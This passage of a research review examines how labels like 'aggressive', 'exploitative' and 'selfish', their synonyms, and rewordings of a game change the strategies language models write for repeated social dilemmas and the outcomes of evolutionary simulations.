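Refining also made the aggressive strategies more cooperative, which was the main reason both models earned more after criticising their own work. One explanation is that the models found better strategies. Another is that the request for criticism suggested an aim the original prompt had left open, earning points, since losing points is an obvious criticism of a strategy for a game with points.

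None of the aggressive strategies scored well. With the Default prompt, each model's cooperative strategies earned about 3 points per round against each other. Willis, Du and colleagues also entered the strategies in a tournament with 11 standard human-written programs, including tit-for-tat and one that moves at random. Both models' aggressive strategies did poorly there, while their cooperative and neutral ones did well. They took this as a sign that the models are better at cooperative strategies, but noted that aggressive ones might do better against other opponents. The results could equally be a sign that neither model treated "aggressive" as meaning "score as many points as possible".

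### Which populations ended up aggressive

The researchers then simulated what happens when successful attitudes spread. In a population of 12 players, everybody plays everybody else. The simulation picks one player to copy, with higher scorers more likely to be picked, and the copy replaces a player picked at random. This continues until all 12 have the same attitude. Evolutionary biologists call this a Moran process.

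Some populations started with four players of each attitude, others with eight aggressive players, two cooperative and two neutral. If attitude made no difference to success, a third of the first kind would end up entirely aggressive, and two thirds of the second kind. In 100 runs for each combination, without noise, the share that ended up aggressive was:

| Prompt style | Starting mix | ChatGPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
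|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 aggressive of 12 | 14% | 4% |
| Refine | 4 aggressive of 12 | 19% | 16% |
| Prose | 4 aggressive of 12 | 13% | 14% |
| Default | 8 aggressive of 12 | 66% | 36% |
| Refine | 8 aggressive of 12 | 49% | 50% |
| Prose | 8 aggressive of 12 | 35% | 41% |

The two models differ a lot with the Default prompt and hardly at all with the others. The payoffs explain the largest gap. In a population with eight aggressive players, one of ChatGPT-4o's aggressive players meets seven others like it, two cooperative players and two neutral ones. Its expected total, in points per round summed over its opponents, is

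$$7(1.81) + 2(2.09) + 2(2.26) = 21.37.$$

A cooperative player in the same population can expect 21.38. Neither attitude has an advantage at the start, so it makes sense that aggression took over about as often as it would by chance. For Claude, the same calculation gives 16.6 for an aggressive player and 20.2 for a cooperative one.

Claude's populations were more resistant to aggression because its aggressive strategies earned so little, even though they defected more. Willis, Du and colleagues warn of a higher risk of aggressive populations with ChatGPT-4o. That warning holds for users who keep typing "aggressive" into a prompt like the Default one, whatever the reason Claude's aggressive strategies earned little. It is riskier to infer that Claude's populations would stay cooperative if users asked for points instead. Noise also removed much of the resistance. With eight aggressive players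 at the start, between 41% and 63% of the noisy populations ended up aggressive, depending on the model and the prompt style.

### The same words given to newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the study with four newer models. The attitudes, prompt styles and numbers of strategies were the same, but this time each provider's model coded its own strategies. The Default results against cooperative strategies separate the three readings unusually well:

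| Model | Aggressive strategies cooperated | They earned | Opponents earned | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 2.400 | 2.397 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.7% | 1.893 | 1.890 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 1.244 | 1.239 | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.5% | 1.079 | 1.074 | 0.005 |

Tit-for-tat allows an opponent to finish at most 5 points ahead over 1,000 rounds, or 0.005 points per round, and all four models reached or came close to that lead. If "aggressive" means finishing ahead, they did about equally well. If it means earning points, Gemini 3.1 Pro did more than twice as well as GPT-5.4 Mini, which ranked first only if the word means hostility.

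The payoff formula also implies that Claude's aggressive and cooperative strategies almost never cooperated in the same round when they played each other, although each cooperated about 30% of the time. This happens when one player defects first and then copies its opponent, while the opponent plays tit-for-tat. They take turns defecting for the rest of the match and average 2.5 points each, when they could have had 3 by cooperating. Two such aggressive players would defect against each other in every round, and Claude's aggressive strategies never cooperated with each other. Claude may have taken "aggressive" to include a hostile opening, but failing to escape the resulting cycle looks more like poor strategy, at least if the aim was to score points.

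Zúñiga Bolívar summarises the results with an "Index of Differential Capabilities", which is the average payoff of a model's aggressive strategies against all three attitudes divided by the average payoff of its cooperative strategies. A value of 1 is supposed to mean that the model is equally capable at both. GPT-5.4 Mini had the lowest value with the Default prompt, 0.454.

A program that defects in every round would score about 0.43 if the cooperative and neutral strategies all played tit-for-tat. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies were therefore close to pure defection in both their scores and their moves. That program takes one line to write, so the index mostly reflects GPT-5.4 Mini's choice to write it and doesn't measure whether the model could have written something better. With the Prose prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned 2.395 points per round against cooperative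 ones, and the model moved from last place to first among the four.

The population results can be misleading in the same way. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the simulation 500 times per condition and describes GPT-5.4 Mini as the most cooperative of the four models. With the Default prompt and equal starting numbers, only 2% of its populations ended up aggressive, compared with 14% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Yet Gemini's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative opponents 25 times as often as GPT-5.4 Mini's did. GPT-5.4 Mini's populations became cooperative partly because its aggressive strategies were too hostile to earn anything.

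Models can also produce similar population results while behaving differently. Zúñiga Bolívar considers Claude Sonnet 4.6 practically indistinguishable from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the balanced populations, where 2% of the newer model's populations and 4% of the older model's ended up aggressive. But the newer model's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones twice as often as the older model's did, and earned 1.89 points instead of 1.42. When eight of the 12 players started out aggressive, 12% of the newer model's populations and 36% of the older model's ended up aggressive.

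Zúñiga Bolívar cautions that differences between providers could come from training, from how models write strategies or from how they code them, and that the results describe one batch of 75 strategies per model and prompt style. The differences could also come from how each model interprets "aggressive".

### A fingerprint for every strategy

In the February 2026 version of their paper, Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied groups instead of pairs and used two labels, "exploitative" and "collective", instead of three. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, a Llama model and Mistral 7B. They had 512 strategies per label and game, for a total of 18,432, twice as many as in the revised version.

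"Exploitative" is at least as ambiguous as "aggressive". An exploitative player might keep others cooperating in order to take advantage of them, or might simply never contribute. In the common pool game, the word can also refer to harvesting, as when people speak of exploiting a forest or a fishery.

There were too many strategies to read, so the researchers compared them by their behaviour. Players see only how many others cooperated, so a group of four has four possible histories after one round (0, 1, 2 or 3 others cooperated), 16 after two and 64 after three. For a short game, a computer can go through every history and record how often a strategy would cooperate after each one. This list of numbers is the strategy's behavioural fingerprint.

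For example, a strategy might cooperate in the first round and afterwards only if at least two others cooperated in the previous round. It defects in round three if three others cooperated in round one and one in round two, but cooperates if those numbers are reversed. A strategy that always cooperates has the same fingerprint entry as this one for the second history but not for the first. The more entries two strategies differ in, the further apart their fingerprints are.

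The February version used fingerprints with 961 histories. The researchers could then average the fingerprints of all strategies that a model wrote for one label, which gives the centre of that set. To measure how far a model separated the two labels, they compared the distance between the centres with the spread within the sets. The revised paper writes this separation as

$$\Delta = \frac{\lVert \bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_S \rVert}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}},$$

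where $\bar{x}_C$ and $\bar{x}_S$ are the two centres and the denominator is the typical distance between a strategy and the centre of its own set. At a value of 1, the gap between the labels is as large as the typical spread within one label.

In the public goods game, the separation ranged from 0.1 for Mistral 7B, where the label hardly changed the average strategy's behavior, to 1.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it changed that behavior a lot.

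If a model's "exploitative" strategies play almost like its "collective" ones, their earnings are weak evidence of how well the model can exploit others. The separation between the strategies doesn't show why they are alike. Mistral might have misinterpreted "exploitative" in this game, or it might have interpreted the word correctly but been unable to turn the idea into rules or working code.

A large separation doesn't show how a model interpreted the labels. When asked to be exploitative, one model could defect in every round and another could build up cooperation and then betray it, and both strategies could be far from the models' collective ones. Separation also rises when a model writes very similar strategies for the same label, because the spread is in the denominator. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini showed less variety than the other four models, so part of Gemini's high value may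 come from its consistency.

Fingerprints also give a lot of weight to the end of the game, because later rounds have more possible histories. In the revised paper, which covers four players and seven rounds, 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to the final round. A strategy that cooperates for six rounds and defects in the last would have a cooperation rate of 25% in its fingerprint, although it cooperates in 86% of the rounds it plays. A patient exploitative strategy could therefore look much like one that defects nearly all the time.

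The prompt template in the appendix of the February version ends by asking for a strategy that fits a "collective mindset", whichever label the researchers used. This may be an error only in the appendix, since the revised paper prints the same line with a gap for the label. If the models did receive the line as first printed, those asked to be exploitative had two conflicting instructions. That probably made their exploitative strategies more like their collective ones, and some models may have given the closing instruction more weight than others. Either way, Gemini's separation of 1.6 shows that it followed the "exploitative" label to a large extent.

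### Groups of one model's strategies

The researchers next ran the test they recommend to developers, which they call self-play. Strategies from one model play together, and the share of exploitative ones goes from none to all. The researchers score the test by the group's total, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A model's groups will score about the same for every mix if the model barely distinguishes the labels, but their scores will collapse if it treats "exploitative" as constant defection, falling to 0 in the public goods game.

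How players interpret "collective" matters at the other end of the range. In the collective risk dilemma with four players, two contributors are enough. If everyone takes "collective" to mean "always contribute", the group gets 8 points per round. On a scale from the worst possible total, 3, to the best, 10, that is a score of 5/7, or 0.71. In very large groups, the score for the same behaviour approaches 0.75. To do better, some players would have to take "collective" to mean maximising the total and hold back their contributions, and they would have to work out who should do so without communicating.

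Willis, Zhao and colleagues concluded in February that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones when the assistants put individual gain first. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for a trend of this kind. It found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas that last a single round, whether or not they reason before answering. But defecting earns more in a single round because nobody can retaliate, so this result doesn't show what the same models would do in a game of 20 rounds.

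Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict between the February conclusion and the finding that newer models' populations still mostly turn cooperative. The two studies differ in the game, group size and how successful attitudes spread, and any of these could explain it. A more literal reading of hostile labels could also produce both results. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated with cooperative ones 2.5% of the time, compared with 26% for ChatGPT-4o's. In a contest between pairs, players who defect that much lose points and die out, so the population becomes cooperative. In a group made up entirely of such players, nobody contributes and the total falls. The same behaviour therefore makes the newer model look nicer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

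This can't be the full explanation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is also new and interpreted "aggressive" more mildly than either of the 2025 models. Still, worse outcomes in exploitative groups aren't enough to show that newer models are better at exploiting others, or more likely to do so without being asked, because they may just be better at following the instruction.

The February version also simulated users who copy successful combinations of model and label. A run stopped when one combination reached 75% of the population, or after 200 generations if none did. In the paper's sample run of the common pool game, played in groups of four, no combination reached 75%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 with the "exploitative" label was the most common at the end.

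### A sensitivity check that kept the labels

Willis, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the prompt's wording affected their results. For one of the three games, they rewrote its description, generated new strategies and compared the fingerprints. DeepSeek R1's behaviour changed most.

The strategies varied by a fairly similar amount under both descriptions of the game, and models that wrote very similar strategies for one also did so for the other. The average distance between two of Gemini's collective strategies was 6.5 under the original prompt and 4.5 under the new one. For Llama and Mistral, it was more than 18 under both.

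Both prompts used the words "exploitative" and "collective" without explaining them. A model that took "exploitative" to mean constant defection under the first description could do the same under the second, and its results would look stable. The check therefore tests whether the description of the game matters, but not whether the models read the labels differently. DeepSeek R1's shift doesn't answer that question either, because a new description could change how a model understands the game, how it reads the label in that context, or both.

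In another check, the researchers raised the multiplier on contributions in the public goods game from 2 to 3 and found very similar self-play results. This is surprising if "collective" means giving some weight to the payoffs of others. In a group of four, contributing requires a weight of 0.33 on each other player's payoff when the multiplier is 2, but only 0.11 when it is 3, so a model with a weight between those values should start to contribute. Perhaps no model's weight fell in that range, or perhaps the models based their strategies on an idea of how a collective or exploitative player behaves, without working out what the payoffs would justify.

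## What changed when four synonyms replaced each word

In May 2026, Willis, Zhao and colleagues presented a revised version of their study at a workshop of AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They kept the three games and strategy generation, but no longer let a single word stand for each attitude. "Exploitative" gave way to a family of four labels called Selfish, and "collective" became one of four labels in a family called Collective:

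| Family | Labels in the prompts |
|---|---|
| Collective | altruistic, benevolent, collective, prosocial |
| Selfish | individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested, selfish |

Each prompt used one of the eight words wherever the template names the attitude. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 128 strategies per word and game. This gave each model 512 strategies per family and game, the same number as for a single word in February, and the three models wrote 9,216 in all.

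### How often the strategies cooperated

In the revised paper's fingerprints for the public goods game, Claude's Collective strategies cooperated after an average of 68% of the possible histories, GPT's after 67% and Gemini's after 39%.

A group of Gemini's strategies would not necessarily cooperate less, even though Gemini's figure looks bad. For each model, the appendix includes the program closest to the average Collective program. We can calculate how often each of these programs cooperates over the same set of histories, in which 0, 1, 2 and 3 opponents cooperate equally often in every round.

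Claude's program always cooperates if at least two of the three others cooperated in the previous round. If one did, it cooperates with 70% probability, and if none did, with 25% probability. The average over the four possible numbers of cooperators is 74%.

GPT's program counts itself towards the half of the group it requires, so after cooperating it needs one other cooperator to continue, which it has in three cases out of four. After defecting, it needs two, which it has in half the cases. If $c_t$ is its cooperation rate in round $t$, then

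$$c_{t+1} = \tfrac{3}{4}\,c_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-c_t),$$

which settles at two thirds, the same as the published average for GPT.

Gemini's program defects if fewer than two others cooperated, and then has a 50% chance in each round of cooperating again. It is stricter in the last round, cooperating after only a quarter of the histories. Because most histories lead up to the last round, its overall cooperation rate is 31%.

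Four copies of any of these programs would all contribute in every round and earn the highest possible total. The programs differ only in how they respond when others defect. Gemini may have read the Collective labels as "do your part as long as others do theirs", or it may have judged that cooperation won't last unless someone punishes free riders. A cooperation rate can't distinguish the first explanation, which is about interpreting the labels, from the second, which is about strategic capability.

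The typical Selfish programs are also hard to interpret. Suppose each one plays 20 rounds of the public goods game with three of the same model's typical Collective programs. These three will keep contributing whatever the fourth player does, because each still has enough contributors around it. The fourth player therefore gets 2.5 points in a round if it defects and 2 if it contributes:

| Fourth player | Rounds in which it contributes | Its points |
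|---|---|---|
| Claude's Selfish program | 8.5 on average | 45.75 |
| GPT's Selfish program | 17 | 41.5 |
| Gemini's Selfish program | 17.7 on average | 41.2 |
| A program that never contributes | 0 | 50 |

Claude's and GPT's programs defect in the first two rounds, so they can detect that nobody retaliates. GPT's program then contributes in every round until the last, and Claude's contributes in about half of those rounds. This could be sensible caution, since the models didn't know which opponents they would face. It could also be poor strategy, or the models may have interpreted the Selfish labels mildly, so that a selfish player still contributes when everyone else does.

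### How far apart the two attitudes were

For each word, the revised paper reports the distance between its strategies and the whole opposing family, again relative to the typical spread within a set. The averages over all eight words are:

| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

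Gemini distinguishes least between the two attitudes in all three games, and it also looks safest in self-play as the share of Selfish strategies grows. In the public goods game, its Collective strategies are the least cooperative of the three models' and its Selfish strategies are the most cooperative. Its Selfish strategies are also far more likely than the other models' to start by cooperating, which Willis, Zhao and colleagues think is the main reason Gemini's groups hold up best in self-play.

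The separation is smallest in the common pool game, where players harvest from a stock that regrows. In later rounds, Claude's Selfish strategies even cooperate more than its Collective ones. Willis, Zhao and colleagues attribute this to Selfish strategies taking more at the start, which leaves a smaller stock that can recover only if the players hold back. A player who wants a large harvest later therefore has reason to hold back, even without caring about the other players.

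### Testing whether the synonyms act as synonyms

Willis, Zhao and colleagues also checked whether each word led to strategies like those of its own family. For a word $X$, they calculated

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{distance from } X \text{ to the rest of its own family}}{\text{distance from } X \text{ to the opposing family}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means a word's strategies are closer to those of its supposed synonyms than to those of its supposed opposites. For example, Claude's "altruistic" strategies in the public goods game are 0.63 from the other Collective strategies and 3.09 from the Selfish ones, for a ratio of 0.20.

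With eight words, three models and three games, there are 72 ratios, and 69 of them are below 1. The three exceptions all come from the word "collective" in the common pool game:

| Ratio for "collective" | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.60 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.59 | 0.45 | 1.05 |

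In that game, every model's "collective" strategies were closer to the Selfish family than to the strategies for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". In the public goods game, Gemini's "collective" strategies were almost as close to the Selfish family as to the strategies for those three words. None of the other seven words had a ratio above 0.60 for any model or game.

"Collective" was one of the two words the February version relied on. Of the four Collective words, it produces the strategies closest to the Selfish ones, for every model in every game. The choice of word also affects comparisons between models. In the public goods game, the gap between "collective" and Selfish strategies is 2.8 times as large for Claude as for Gemini, but 1.9 times as large if we average the other three Collective words instead.

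"Collective" may have failed in the common pool game because the models took it to mean maximising the group's total. In the last round of this game, harvesting as much as possible takes nothing from the other players, because each player's share of the stock is fixed and there is no next round to save it for. A player who wants the largest total should therefore defect in the last round, just like a selfish player, while an altruistic player might hold back out of habit or principle. In the public goods game, by contrast, a contribution still helps the group in the last round. Since three quarters of the fingerprint histories lead up to the last round, this one decision could move "collective" a long way towards the Selfish family.

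The published averages only partly support this explanation. Gemini's Collective strategies defect much more in the last round of the common pool game, but Claude's and GPT's show no strong increase. But "Collective" makes up only a quarter of each average, so a change limited to that word would be hard to see. Comparing the last-round moves for each of the four words separately would show whether the explanation is right.

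Words that mean the same to people may affect a model differently. Jones and colleagues call it an "inadequate update" when a phrase fails to change a model's output as people would expect, such as when a request for a "thorough" text doesn't make it more detailed. "Collective" in the common pool game looks like a case of this, at least if we expect a collective player to act much like a prosocial one. A word can also change a model's output in a way people wouldn't expect. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes teaching Google's Gemma model invented words for particular kinds of answers and then asking it for synonyms. Many of these were "machine-only synonyms", which work on the model but wouldn't occur to a person. For example, asking Gemma for an "unrivaled" answer made it more flattering. A dictionary is therefore not enough for choosing alternative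 labels, and Willis, Zhao and colleagues were right to compare the resulting behaviour.

Their test is lenient, though. A word passes if it is closer to its own family than to the opposite one, even if it differs a lot from both. We can set a stricter standard by asking how far apart the centres would be by chance if the words were perfect synonyms. The test compares 128 strategies for one word with 384 for the other three, so the typical distance would be about

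$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{128}+\tfrac{1}{384}} \approx 0.10.$$

Of the 72 distances between a word and its own family, 42 are at least twice what we would expect from sampling alone. So most of the time, changing the word changed the strategies by more than sampling would, even when the new word was a synonym that passed the test.

### Claude Haiku 4.5 in both versions

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the only model that appears in both versions, and its results in the evolution simulations differed greatly between them. In February, its "exploitative" strategies won all 100 runs of the public goods game in groups of 64, reaching at least 75% of the population after 14 generations on average. In May, its Selfish strategies held 8% of the population in the same game and group size. An equal share among the six combinations of model and attitude would have been 17%.

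The new words may have made Claude's strategies milder. Willis, Zhao and colleagues wrote in February that Claude's exploitative strategies defected consistently, but its typical Selfish program from May, which it wrote for the word "individualistic", does not. If 20 other players in a group of 64 contributed in the previous round, the program contributes with 30% probability, except near the start and in the final round. GPT's typical Selfish program stops contributing for good after two such rounds. Everyone in a group receives the same share of the pot, so a player who contributes less than another always earns more.

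If Claude's Selfish strategies had still defected in every round, no other strategy in the same group could have earned more than they did. They would then probably not have lost so badly to GPT's, which took 66% of the population in a variant where each user played 16 games per generation instead of four. So Claude's strategies probably became milder, although "consistently" may have allowed for some contributions even in February.

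The label can't take sole credit, however, because much else changed between the versions:

| | February | May |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's rivals | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 Mini |
| What players learn after a round | Everyone's actions and payoffs | How many others cooperated |
| Who copies whom | The top 64 keep their model and attitude; the rest copy others in proportion to payoff | Users are more likely to copy someone the more that person out-earns them |
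| Reported result | The most common combination at the end of each run | Each combination's average share of the population |
| Histories in a fingerprint | 961 | 5,461 |

The length of the histories affects the fingerprints and the separation between attitudes, but not the evolution results. Any of the other changes could have affected Claude's share. If the February prompts ended by asking for a "collective mindset" whatever the label, correcting that line should have made Claude's Selfish strategies harsher, so the correction can't explain why they became milder.

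The revised paper tests one of these choices by varying the selection strength, which controls how much a difference in payoff affects who copies whom. In large public goods groups, Claude's Selfish strategies held 18% of the population under weak selection, about an equal share, and 5% under strong selection. They held 6% in the variant with 16 games per generation. None of these results is close to Claude's February result. In the common pool game, though, its Selfish strategies still had the largest share in groups of 64 in the 16-game variant, with 36% to GPT's 31%.

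The rivals are probably the most important of the other changes. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, show how much the winner of such a simulation depends on who else takes part, even when no prompt contains an attitude label. They had five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, play the collective-risk game by the rules of the original human experiment, in which six players who miss a shared target can lose everything they have kept. The researchers measured how well the models did in groups made up of one or two models, and used these payoffs to simulate a population in which users copy each other. A user copies another with probability

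$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much more the other user earns and $\beta$ is the selection strength. If $\beta$ is close to zero, users copy each other half the time whatever they earn. If it is large, they nearly always copy someone who earns more, and hardly ever someone who earns less.

In a population of six, Qwen3-235B did best, and it tended to contribute least relative to the rest of its group. In a population of 30, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did best when the risk of losing everything was moderate or high. It contributed exactly its fair share in almost every game against copies of itself. The winner changed once the population reached seven or eight. The winners stayed the same under stronger selection, but changed under weak selection and when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the candidates. Some of Claude's fall from first place in the public goods game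 could therefore have happened even if its strategies had stayed the same.

GPT-5.4 Mini's results also depended heavily on the game. Its Selfish strategies took over the large groups in the revised study, but Zúñiga Bolívar found that its populations were the most cooperative of four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player in a pair can punish a defector without hurting anyone else, but a player in a group of 64 who stops contributing in order to punish one defector also punishes the other 62. Hostile strategies are therefore much safer in large groups.

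Some of the February findings survived the change of words. On the scale from the worst possible group total to the best, the February populations in groups of 64 ended at 12% in the public goods game, 20% in the collective risk dilemma and 5% in the common pool game. In May, with 16 games per generation, the figures were 4%, 23% and 14%. The warning that imitation leads to poor outcomes in large groups therefore holds for both sets of labels. The results for small groups were less stable. In the public goods game, the figure for groups of four rose from 20% to 63%. The winning model also changed, and that is the result people are most likely to use to compare the models' strategic capability.

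### What four words average out

To see what the synonyms achieve, we can split a model's score for a word into three parts. Suppose model $m$ gets the score

$$s_{mw} = c_m + r_m + e_{mw}$$

for word $w$. Here $c_m$ is the effect of the model's strategic capability, $r_m$ is the effect of how it reads the whole family of words, and $e_{mw}$ is the quirk of this particular word. (Real scores needn't add up so neatly.) Averaging over four words halves the typical size of the quirk if the quirks are independent. It does nothing to $r_m$, which the average still can't distinguish from $c_m$.

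Reducing the quirks is worthwhile, because they can be large and can differ between models. "Opportunistic" is the clearest case. These are the distances between each Selfish word's strategies and the Collective family:

| Label | Public goods: Claude | Public goods: GPT | Collective risk: Claude | Collective risk: GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| individualistic | 1.65 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 2.54 |
| opportunistic | 1.89 | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.62 |
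| self-interested | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 2.41 |
| selfish | 1.82 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 3.10 |

In both games, "opportunistic" was the Selfish word that moved Claude's strategies furthest from its Collective ones, but it moved GPT's the least. A researcher who used only "opportunistic" would conclude that Claude separates the two attitudes more than GPT does, while one who used only "selfish" would conclude the opposite. This is a wording-by-model interaction, the part of a wording's effect that differs from one model to another. If a word had the same effect on every model, it would change all the scores but not the comparison between models.

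"Opportunistic" and "individualistic" are different requests. An individualist looks after their own interests and may pay little attention to what others do, while an opportunist watches for openings and may cooperate for a while to have something to exploit later. In a repeated game, a capable player could understand both words correctly and write quite different strategies for them. The Collective family is also mixed, since an altruist gives up points for others, while a collective player might want the largest total for everyone, including itself. In the collective risk dilemma, an altruist might keep contributing after enough others have done so, even though this lowers the group's total.

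An average over four such synonyms describes a population of users in which a quarter type "opportunistic", a quarter "individualistic" and so on. It doesn't correspond to any single aim. Averaging is reasonable if the researcher wants a rough picture of what selfish users get and doesn't know which words they prefer. But a model that is excellent at one of the four requests and poor at another could get the same average as one that is mediocre at all of them.

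The synonyms also changed some models' strategies more than others'. In the public goods game, GPT wrote noticeably different strategies for the four Selfish words, with distances of 0.20, 0.58, 0.23 and 0.60 between each word and the rest of its family. Gemini's strategies were nearly the same for all four, with distances of 0.13, 0.06, 0.12 and 0.16, hardly more than we would expect by chance. They were also about equally distant from its Collective strategies, at between 0.77 and 0.82.

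Gemini's Selfish strategies may be mild because it interprets all of these words mildly, or because it interprets them as a request for points and selects early cooperation as the best way to get them. In either case, the average over the family would be mild too, and Willis, Zhao and colleagues would have found the same agreement between the four synonyms.

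## Rewording the game while keeping its payoffs

The synonym test changed the attitude label and kept the description of the game. Researchers can also do the reverse and describe the same game in different words. In a payoff-preserving rewording, the players have the same actions and the same information as before, and every combination of actions earns them the same payoffs. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, write the condition on payoffs as an equation for two players. A new text $f$ may rename the actions, so a map $\ell_i^f$ turns each of player $i$'s old actions into its new name. The rewording preserves the payoffs if, for both players and every pair of actions,

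$$u_i^f\big(\ell_1^f(a_1),\,\ell_2^f(a_2)\big) = u_i(a_1,a_2).$$

For example, "cooperate" could become "keep the price high" and "defect" could become "cut the price", as long as two players who keep the price high still get 3 points each.

A player who cares only about the payoffs has no reason to play differently when only the wording of the game changes. Rewording is therefore a convenient check on a game test, because we know in advance that a model should play as it did before.

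### The Wall Street Game

People often play a game differently when it is reworded, even if its payoffs stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play several rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma, called the "Wall Street Game" for some and the "Community Game" for others. In the first round, about a third of the Wall Street players cooperated, compared with about two thirds of the Community players. Dormitory advisers had nominated the students as likely cooperators or likely defectors, but the name of the game predicted their choices much better than the nominations did.

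Researchers disagree about why names matter. A name could change people's preferences, so that players of the Community Game care more about the other person, or their beliefs, so that they expect the other person to cooperate and want to do the same. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?*, had one player choose after seeing the other's move. The second player then has nothing to guess, so a name that works through preferences should still affect their choice. The name made no difference, which favours the belief explanation. But the two explanations are hard to separate completely. Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2011), in *The framing of games and the psychology of play*, argue that beliefs in turn affect motives, for example when people feel guilty about letting down someone who expects them to cooperate.

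### A business meeting or a talk between friends

An early study of language models found even larger effects. Lorè and Heydari (2024), in *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure versus contextual framing*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 play four games in five different stories, 300 times for each combination. Besides the Prisoner's Dilemma, the games were Snowdrift, where it pays to do the opposite of the other player, Stag Hunt, where it pays to do the same, and Prisoner's Delight, where cooperating always earns more. These are the cooperation rates in two of the stories, a business meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends:

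| Game | GPT-3.5: business | GPT-3.5: friends | GPT-4: business | GPT-4: friends | LLaMa-2: business | LLaMa-2: friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 9% | 32% | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
| Snowdrift | 13% | 34% | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| Stag Hunt | 17% | 34% | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Prisoner's Delight | 19% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The figures come from *Same Game, Different Story*, which contains no new experiments. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read the rates off Lorè and Heydari's published charts and converted them into counts out of 300, so each figure is approximate. The friends story raised cooperation by 44 percentage points on average, but they report 31 points as their main estimate because they chose to shrink every effect by 30% to be conservative. The 30% has no basis in the data, and chart-reading errors could hardly explain a change from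 0% to 99%.

GPT-4 clearly distinguished between the games in the business story and cooperated in nearly all of them in the friends story. GPT-3.5 changed least between the stories, but it wasn't the better player. In the business version of Prisoner's Delight, it defected about 80% of the time, although defecting earns fewer points than cooperating whatever the other player does. A model's choices can be stable because neither the story nor the payoffs affect them much.

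Snowdrift helps test whether a model's beliefs about the other player could explain these results. Defecting is the best reply to cooperation in that game, so if the friends story only made a model more confident that the other player would cooperate, a model maximizing its own points should have defected more. Instead, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 switched to cooperation. They either gave some weight to the friend's payoff or reciprocated the cooperation they expected.

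The friends in the story were also trying to reach a compromise, which comes close to telling the model how to behave. The rewording kept the payoffs, but it may have suggested an aim to the model, much as an attitude label does.

In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) tested a much wider range of stories. They had a Llama model write 100 short stories for each combination of a topic, a real or imaginary world, and a relationship between the characters. Each story was supposed to contain a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the tested models saw it twice, with the letters for the two choices swapped. GPT-4o cooperated with allies 72% of the time and with enemies 44%. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 54% and 40%. Some combinations of features had much larger effects. In stories about fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated with an ally 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary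 one.

These stories don't satisfy the definition above, because they describe the outcomes without giving the payoffs. An ally who feels "frustrated" after a betrayal might affect a model's choice more than 0 points in a table, and the Llama model may have written some stories that weren't Prisoner's Dilemmas. Still, choices varied just as much when a model explicitly recognised the Prisoner's Dilemma in the story.

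### A bluffing game in three wordings

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) used a bluffing game of ten rounds. In each round, both players get a secret number from 1 to 6 and claim a number that is at least as high. The higher claim earns 3 points, and equal claims earn 1 point each. Each player also decides in advance how high the other's claim must be for them to challenge it. A player who catches a bluff gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4, while a player who challenges an honest claim loses 2 points and the other player gains 2.

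If a share $p$ of claims at some level are bluffs, challenging them earns on average

$$4p - 2(1-p),$$

which is zero when $p = 1/3$. Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, in which players bluff just enough to make challenging worth nothing. They always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a higher number. Players with a number from 1 to 3 therefore bluff two thirds of the time.

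The researchers described the game in three ways and had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each play ten games against itself with each description. This is how often the models bluffed when their number was 3 or lower:

| Wording | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
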